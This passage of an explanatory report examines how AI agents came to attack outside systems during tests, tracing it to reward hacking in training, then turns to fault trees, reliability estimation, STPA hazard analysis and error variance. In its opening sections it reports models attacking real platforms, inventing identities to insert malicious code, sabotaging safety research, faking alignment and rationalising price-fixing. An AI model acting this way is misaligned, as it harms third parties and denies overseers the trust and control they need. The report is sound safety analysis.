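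The comparison with the earlier version suggests that the added training probably caused the difference. A related simulation was based on an incident in which OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. In that simulation, a version of Opus 4.8 trained to reward hack attacked the platform in 38% of runs, while eight production models, including Mythos 5, never did.

That last result also counts against a simple explanation of the real incidents. One might expect Mythos 5 to carry out the simulated attack at least occasionally if reward hacking had shaped it in the same way as the experimental model. The production mix contained mostly sound environments, so a smaller amount of reward hacking could have had a narrower effect. The experiment shows that enough faulty environments can produce this kind of behaviour, but not how much they contributed to Mythos 5's.

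Anthropic researchers had reached a similar conclusion in November 2025 in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, which mez-coder summarises under the same title. They first taught a model about cheating methods by including invented documents as 1% of its training text. One method was to make a program exit early so that its tests appeared to pass. They then trained the model on real coding environments where these methods earned reward.

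The model learned to cheat, and it also began to sabotage safety research, cooperate with malicious users and pretend to be aligned. These behaviours were much more varied than the cheating that had been rewarded. Because the researchers had supplied the cheating methods, the study did not show how often models would discover them unaided. The experiment with 80 environments is closer to ordinary training in this respect, because models had found many of its exploits themselves.

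Further safety training with chat-style prompts made the 2025 model behave well in chats, but it still misbehaved when working as an agent, according to Intelligibberish's *Anthropic's Own Research Shows How AI Learns to Lie and Sabotage* (2026). A developer who tested only conversations could therefore think the problem was solved. Telling the model during training that reward hacking was acceptable nearly eliminated the most blatant misbehaviour in other situations (IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'*). This suggests that cheating spreads to other behaviour mainly when the model learns to see it as forbidden.

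### A faulty test, a trained disposition, or both

One interpretation is that the test was mostly to blame. Anthropic gave the models false information and no list of permitted targets, and some models had tasks they could neither complete nor abandon. One fictional target had the same name as a real website. Anthropic still believes that the incidents would not have happened if the environments had been properly isolated.

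An accident in Britain is hard to blame on the test alone. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, reviewed 122 runs of its own security tests and found 19 cases of unsanctioned behaviour across ten runs. The institute had deliberately given the models internet access. In one run, Mythos 5 invented identities and tried to get malicious code into a real software project. Anthropic later judged this behaviour severe (Arghire, 2026, *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack*).

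The institute's follow-up found that Mythos 5 often wrongly concluded that its targets were simulated, according to TecnoAndroid's *Claude Mythos 5 attacca GitHub durante un test di sicurezza*. Telling the model that a real person was involved did not reduce the rate of attacks. This is more worrying than Anthropic's own experiment, in which plainly telling the model that the system was real stopped the original attack. The two tests used different situations and wording, so relying on such a statement as a safeguard would be unwise.

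The attacks most plausibly required both the test conditions and the model's disposition. Without the open connection, the models could not have reached the outside organisations, and a model more willing to stop would probably not have attacked them. The British case suggests that the disposition does not depend on a false statement about internet access, although the model was again failing at its assigned task. Impossible or stalled tasks deserve particular attention because they preceded several of the attacks and also occurred in the flawed training environments.

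Anthropic had seen milder forms of both problems before. In a business simulation, a Claude model called Fable 5 rationalised taking part in price-fixing after calling it unethical. Mythos Preview had recklessly searched for users' credentials. Seven of the eight models tested on simulated tasks that required crossing a boundary tried to cross it in at least some runs, and those tasks involved ordinary software and data work, not security. The tendency to get around obstacles is therefore not limited to Mythos 5 or to hacking exercises.

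### The company's account and METR's investigation

Anthropic has a commercial interest in how people explain these incidents. The July diagnosis was mainly a configuration error, which is easier to fix than a model's disposition. In November the company was preparing for what could be the largest stock offering ever, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Anthropic's September finding that newer models behave better also favours the products it now sells.

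Anthropic's September assessment was less favourable than the one it replaced. At release, Anthropic had rated Mythos 5's behaviour as roughly comparable to that of Opus 4.8. It later admitted that it had made a mistake in training the model and that its tests before release had not revealed misalignment this severe. It also published the full Mythos 5 record, so others can check its interpretation of the model's words. To check its claims about training, they would need access to the training environments and earlier versions of the model.

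According to *Edition 14* (Hakan, 2026), a member of an online group that tracks AI agents correctly identified the software package that Mythos 5 had published. This outside confirmation supports Anthropic's account of the event but does not test its explanation.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, agreed to investigate the incidents independently. The initial eight-week agreement can be extended. It gives METR access to records beyond the period of the incidents and allows employees to share confidential information. Shortly before the first disclosure, METR had called for inquiries that trace an agent's motives back to its training and let outside experts run the models and analyse the training data (The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*).

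METR had not published findings on the Claude incidents by 5 November 2026. The report it released that day was about the speed of Anthropic's research and was separate from the investigation (The Indian Express, *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*). That report gives some idea of how independent METR can be. METR takes no payment for such work, although AI companies give it access to their models. It concluded that Anthropic's public risk report had understated how fast development was accelerating, but Anthropic's redactions prevented it from publishing more detailed estimates. Similar redactions in the incident investigation could make the training causes particularly hard for outsiders to check.

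## Adapting fault trees and reliability estimates to trained components

Engineers could apply fault trees to trained systems with few changes if learned components failed in the same ways as other software. In *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017) examined which parts of the standard, which covers the functional safety of road vehicles, a learned component would disrupt. They concluded that learned components do fail in the same ways as other software, because they have special faults but no special failure modes.

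The developer of a neural network can choose a bad network design, learning algorithm or training set, and these faults have no equivalent in an ordinary program. Other faults seem specific to neural networks but are ordinary software faults. If a connection in a running network changes at random, for example, the fault is in the software that runs the network. All these faults can only make the component produce incorrect outputs for more inputs or more often. Most failures of hand-written software are also incorrect outputs for some input, so Salay and colleagues saw no need to change the standard's rules for analysing failures.

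Fault trees work well for tracing what follows from a model's failure. *Requirements and Risks II*, a set of university teaching slides by Kang, includes the model's mistake as an event in a fault tree. Students assume that the mistake will happen sooner or later and change the design so that it cannot cause harm alone. In a lane-keeping system, for example, a second, infrared sensor adds another event to the minimal cut set.

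Siva Kumar and colleagues disagree, and present the failures of trained systems as meaningfully different from those of traditional software. But most of their six kinds of unintentional failure, such as incomplete testing, are causes of failure, which Salay and colleagues would call faults. "Side effects" are harder to classify. A system disrupts its surroundings while pursuing its goal, and the harm can come from a series of actions that each look acceptable. An engineer could count the whole series as one wrong output, but "wrong output" would then cover anything a system might do and no longer help anyone foresee a failure.

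Salay and colleagues are therefore right about a failure's consequences, but their argument has little bearing on predicting or repairing one. Other parts of their paper describe real differences in those areas.

### Determinism and missing specifications

Randomness does not distinguish trained components from hand-written programs. A network with fixed weights gives the same output for the same input if the machine does the arithmetic in the same way, and a developer can turn off a language model's random choice of tokens. The Therac-25's program was hand-written, yet its results depended on how fast the operator typed.

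A more important difference is that learned components usually lack a complete specification. ISO 26262 assumes that developers first specify what a component should do and then check each stage of development against that specification. A training set cannot replace the specification because it contains only some of the possible inputs. Salay and colleagues doubt that anyone could fully specify how to recognise a pedestrian, since people seem to need examples as well as rules to learn such categories. They suggest conventional programming for tasks that developers can specify fully, and partial specifications for the rest. For example, a rule that pedestrians are at most nine feet tall lets the software discard any taller detection. This removes some false alarms but doesn't help with pedestrians that the component misses.

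The missing specification also limits software fault-tree analysis. An engineer could in principle trace a network's calculations backwards. But the dangerous event is that the network reports no pedestrian when one is present, and nobody can write "a pedestrian is present" as a condition on pixels.

Hand-written programs also have gaps in their specifications, as the air traffic software did at Greenwich. But once someone notices a gap, a programmer can state the missing rule exactly.

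### Repairs that spread

A very small model is enough to show how retraining can cause a regression. Suppose it identifies cyclists from three features (whether an object moves, has a reflector and has a post), each either 0 or 1. It multiplies the features $x$ by weights $w$ and reports a cyclist if the sum, $w \cdot x$, is above zero. With weights $(-0.4,\ 0.2,\ -0.5)$, a cyclist with features $x_1 = (1, 1, 0)$ scores $-0.2$, so the model misses them.

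A simple training step adds a multiple $\eta$ of $x_1$ to the weights. The score of any other input $x_2$ then changes by

$$\eta\,(x_1 \cdot x_2),$$

so every object that shares a feature with the cyclist is affected. The table uses an $\eta$ of 0.5. The last column shows a more careful edit, which adds 0.5 to the first weight only because the developer wants to leave the signpost's score unchanged.

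| Object | Features | Original score | After the training step | After the careful edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyclist | (1, 1, 0) | −0.2, wrong | 0.8, right | 0.3, right |
| Signpost with reflector | (0, 1, 1) | −0.3, right | 0.2, wrong | −0.3, right |
| Windblown bag | (1, 0, 0) | −0.4, right | 0.1, wrong | 0.1, wrong |

The edit protects the signpost but causes a regression on the bag. If the developer had thought of the bag, adding 0.5 to the second weight and subtracting 0.5 from the third would have fixed the error on the cyclist without changing the other two scores. A large network has far more weights, so a developer can protect many more inputs. But an edit that preserves every answer on a list may still change the answers for other inputs.

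Retraining also makes earlier safety work harder to reuse. Salay and colleagues point out that a slightly different training set can change a network's internal structure arbitrarily, even if its behaviour stays similar. Safeguards around the model can also become outdated. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) warn in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* that when a company replaces the model behind a coding agent, the agent's behaviour changes overnight while its monitors remain tuned to the old model.

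Even a successful repair to one component can make the whole system worse. *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* (Nushi, Kamar and colleagues, 2017) studied this in an image-captioning system from 2015. A visual detector listed words for what it detected in the image, a language model generated 500 possible captions without access to the image, and a reranker chose one. The researchers paid online workers to correct each component's output by hand, fed the corrections back into the system, and asked workers to judge the new captions. This let them estimate the effect of a repair without building it.

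| Output corrected by hand | Satisfactory captions, of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| None | 57.8% |
| Detector: activities only | 57.1% |
| Detector: objects only | 69.1% |
| Detector: objects and activities | 68.0% |
| Language model | 59.3% |
| Reranker | 73.6% |
| All three components | 86.9% |

Correcting the activities did not help, partly because the language model could not always form sensible sentences from the corrected words. In one case, workers removed the wrongly detected word "computer" from the word list for a picture of a teddy bear wearing glasses. The language model assigned a low probability to a teddy bear in glasses, and the new caption mentioned a person instead.

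The fall from 57.8% to 57.1% amounts to only seven captions and could be due to chance, so the individual examples are better evidence that a correction can do harm. The ranking of the components is clearer, because correcting the reranker helped more than correcting the detector, even though the system's designers had expected improvements to the detector to help most. The detector had a vocabulary of only 1,000 words, so the percentages are now of historical interest. The problem still occurs, as when a new prediction method in Waymo's cars triggered an old rule.

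### Models that make the same mistakes

Engineers often protect against a failing part by adding a second one, so that harm requires both to fail. Salay and colleagues recommend this for pedestrian recognition, with different models and training sets. In a set of slides, Kang asks whether learned components fail independently, as many mechanical parts can reasonably be assumed to. Models trained on similar data probably don't, because they lack the same rare examples. A second model then adds much less protection than its error rate suggests, as with smoke detectors that share a power supply.

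A majority vote among models can be less reliable than the best model alone. In *Architecture-based Software Reliability incorporating Fault Tolerant Machine Learning*, Nafreen, Bhattacharya and Fiondella trained three types of classifier to predict from sensor readings when an aircraft engine would need maintenance. They calculated that a larger system relying on these predictions would be 73.95% reliable with the best classifier and 68.48% reliable with a majority vote. The neural network performed erratically, and its mistakes tended to coincide with those of the other two.

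Those were small classifiers, but better models may not solve the problem. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that more capable models make more similar errors. A backup that works on a different principle should fail more independently. Kang's example is a simple controller that overrides a learned one when the learned controller's steering commands look risky, for instance when it ignores a slippery road.

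### Estimating reliability cell by cell

A fault tree also needs a probability for the learned component's mistakes. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, estimate it by dividing the possible inputs into small cells. If $q_i$ is the probability that the next input falls in cell $i$, and $\lambda_i$ is the component's error rate within that cell, then the overall error rate is

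$$\lambda = \sum_i q_i\,\lambda_i.$$

The $q_i$ together form the operational profile. A rough example, with only three cells, is a component that recognises traffic lights in different weather.

| Conditions | Error rate | Share of inputs in summer | Contribution | Share of inputs in winter | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.1% | 90% | 0.09% | 70% | 0.07% |
| Rain | 1% | 9% | 0.09% | 20% | 0.20% |
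| Low sun | 10% | 1% | 0.10% | 10% | 1.00% |
| All | | | 0.28% | | 1.27% |

The component fails about four and a half times as often in winter as in summer, although its weights are the same. More testing would be most useful in low sun, which causes over a third of the errors in summer and nearly four fifths in winter.

A growth model based only on the total number of failures could not have predicted the winter figure, but the cell method can if the error rate within each cell stays the same. This is doubtful for a cell as broad as "rain", because winter rain may be heavier, so Dong and colleagues use much smaller cells. They make the cells narrower than the smallest distance between examples with different labels, because they want all the inputs in a cell to have the same correct answer.

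The first demonstration used points in a square divided into 62,500 cells. The estimated error rate was 0.489%, with an upper bound of 0.490% at 97.5% confidence, but the network got 1.8% of its test points wrong. If those points represent real use, the estimate was far too low.

One likely reason is how the researchers handled cells that contained no data. They sampled random points in each one and took the network's most common answer as correct, so a network that is consistently wrong throughout such a cell appears to be right. The narrow bound does not reflect this problem, because it covers only the uncertainty of the estimates when the method's assumptions hold.

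Dong and colleagues connect these estimates to fault trees by starting with an acceptable accident rate and working out the failure rate each component can have. Suppose an underwater robot is allowed to hit at most one in 100,000 obstacles, and an independent emergency stop fails once in 100 times. The learned component can then miss at most one obstacle in 1,000. But if the emergency stop relies on the same camera as the learned component, the two may fail together, so the learned component has to miss far fewer.

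Images are much harder because the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of pixels. Dividing each pixel's brightness into just three ranges produces about $10^{374}$ cells for grey images of 28 by 28 pixels. Dong and colleagues therefore compress images into a short list of features, estimate the operational profile from those, and test only a sample of cells around existing images. This makes the calculation possible but provides little information about images unlike the existing ones. Testing also takes nearly seven seconds per cell for small colour photographs, so 10,000 cells tested one after another would take about 19 hours.

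The method is also harder to apply to open-ended text. Two requests that differ only by the word "not" may need opposite answers, so cells in which one answer is always right are hard to define. A question can also have many acceptable answers. The method assumes that successive inputs are independent, but each message in a conversation depends on the earlier ones, and an agent's actions change what it encounters next. A developer could still define broad cells, such as requests for medical advice, and estimate an error rate for each, but those rates would depend heavily on which requests the testers chose.

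### Road standards for systems with no broken part

ISO 26262 defines a hazard as a potential source of harm caused by "malfunctioning behaviour". This definition fits a failed sensor better than it fits the test car in Tempe, whose software followed its braking rules as written. Salay and colleagues recommended a broader definition, mainly because drivers may trust automation too much even when nothing malfunctions.

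*Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (ISO 21448, 2022) deals with hazards that arise from functional insufficiencies, which are inadequate specifications or poor performance by a system with no broken parts. An analyst looks for triggering conditions, circumstances in which an insufficiency leads to dangerous behaviour. In the Tempe crash, one insufficiency was that the software discarded an object's history whenever its label changed. The triggering condition was a person pushing a bicycle across the road, whom the classifier could not label consistently. A fault tree would join the two with an AND gate.

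This wording avoids some of the argument over whether training was inadequate or the world had changed, because the analyst must name both the weakness and the circumstance. It does not help analysts find triggering conditions they haven't thought of. The standard also excludes deliberate actions that clearly violate the system's intended use, which ISO calls feature abuse. ISO published a separate specification on AI in road vehicles, ISO/PAS 8800, in 2024.

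### Looking for unsafe control actions

Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA) looks for hazards in the way the parts of a system control one another. Nancy Leveson, who investigated the Therac-25, developed it with John Thomas. Analysts first list the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. They then draw a diagram of who or what gives commands to whom, and what information comes back. For every command, they consider four ways in which it could be unsafe, as Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, explains:

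- Nobody gives the command when it is needed.
- Someone gives it when it is dangerous, or gives the wrong command.
- It comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order.
- It lasts too long or stops too soon.

Finally, the analysts work out how each unsafe command could arise. At Tempe, asking how a braking command could come late would have led them to the one-second delay before emergency braking, without assuming that a part had failed.

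*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes a language-model agent that resolves clashes in a user's calendar. The user adds an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease, and the appointment clashes with a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and emails the user's colleagues the reason. The calendar and the email program both work correctly, and the message is true, but the user has lost their privacy.

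The researchers' analysis leads to a rule that an email must not contain information that should be kept private from its recipient. They want software outside the agent to enforce the rule by checking every tool call before it runs. An automated search of a formal model of such a system, limited to a certain number of steps, found leaks without the rule but none with it. This gives much stronger assurance than having another language model check the emails. But the assurance depends on correct privacy labels, and the researchers have not yet built the enforcement software.

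STPA also works on systems with trained components, with some changes. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, applied it to a sepsis warning for premature babies, an insulin controller trained by reinforcement learning, and text-to-image models. They could use all the usual steps but had to allow for opaque models and disagreement about what counts as harm. The method normally treats a learned component as a single box, so it may not explain why the component errs. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) therefore extends STPA's diagrams to the stages of training and the layers of a network.

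Mylius tried STPA on a frontier model in 2025, and in 2026 Carlucci and colleagues applied it to a coding agent in an imaginary AI company modeled on what real companies have published. They didn't use fault trees because these trace harm to the failure of individual parts and assume a clear triggering event. That objection is too strong, since the tree for the Tempe crash included design rules that worked exactly as written. But an analyst has to identify such rules before adding them to a tree, and STPA's four questions are a good way to do that.

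One hazard in the 2026 trial is that an order to stop the agent comes too late. Published descriptions of monitoring suggest a delay of about 30 minutes. An agent that acts every ten seconds would take 180 more actions in that time, so even a perfect monitor might not prevent the harm. The researchers also used a related method to look for gradual changes. They warn that if one team sets the rules for testing, monitoring and code review, pressure to work faster could weaken all three at once. That pressure would be a common cause of failure in all three, although each small change might seem reasonable at the time.

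Carlucci and colleagues did not rank these hazards or assign them probabilities, because they had no operational data. They also acknowledge that other analysts would draw different diagrams and find different hazards. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) describes STPA as labour-intensive, but the work does not always require a large team. Mylius cites a Google trial in which two engineers worked part-time for five months and found defects that, if fixed early, would probably have prevented at least four major incidents.

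### Consistent and erratic failures

Two systems with the same failure rate can be very different to investigate if one fails on the same tasks every time and the other fails occasionally on all of them. Hägele and colleagues distinguish these patterns by splitting a model's error into bias, which is consistent across repeated attempts, and variance, which changes from one attempt to the next.

For a task that a model either passes or fails, let $p$ be its pass rate over many attempts. The error can then be written as

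$$1-p = (1-p)^2 + p(1-p),$$

where the first term on the right is the squared bias and the second is the variance. To get the share of error due to variance for several tasks, the researchers add up the variance and divide it by the total error. The table compares two imaginary systems that each attempt 100 tasks and fail 10% of the time.

| | Ten tasks always fail | Every task fails one time in ten |
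|---|---|---|
| Share of error due to variance | 0% | 90% |
| Chance that a failed task fails again | 100% | 10% |
| Failure rate after a majority vote of three independent attempts | 10% | 2.8% |

If a system consistently fails the same ten tasks in a test set, an investigator can reproduce a failure with one rerun, and a list of those tasks predicts every future failure on the set. If the system fails erratically, no such list exists and an investigator learns very little from a successful rerun, but repeating each task and taking a vote removes most of the failures.

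Hägele and colleagues tested several language models from 2025 on science questions, programming tasks and safety questions, usually at least 30 times per question. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. Longer attempts at the same question were also more erratic than shorter ones, with about the same accuracy, so the pattern was not only due to hard questions taking longer.

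The effect of model size was less clear. In one model family, larger models were more consistent on easy questions. On the hardest questions, their errors tended to become more erratic, but this trend was noisy. The larger models still made fewer errors overall. The researchers expect future AI accidents to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

That forecast goes somewhat beyond the experiments. A model that always gives the same wrong answer to a chemistry question has high bias, but it may not be pursuing any goal. A harmful tendency can also be fairly consistent without appearing every time. For example, Mythos 5 declined the next step towards publishing malicious software in 23% of reruns. If declining counts as a pass, only about 23% of its error at that point was variance.

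Voting is also less useful for agents than for questions with fixed answers. In one of the experiments, averaging several answers reduced the variance roughly in proportion to their number. But an agent that sends an email or deletes a file usually can't undo that and try again, so its developer would have to compare several proposed actions before letting the agent carry one out.

The tasks in these experiments had clear correct answers, and Hägele and colleagues do not think the models' training had rewarded the wrong thing. When training does reward the wrong thing, they worry that consistent error will come to dominate as models improve. This probably happened with the April 2025 version of ChatGPT. Voting among several of its answers would have done little to reduce the flattery, because the same training had made all of them more likely to be flattering.
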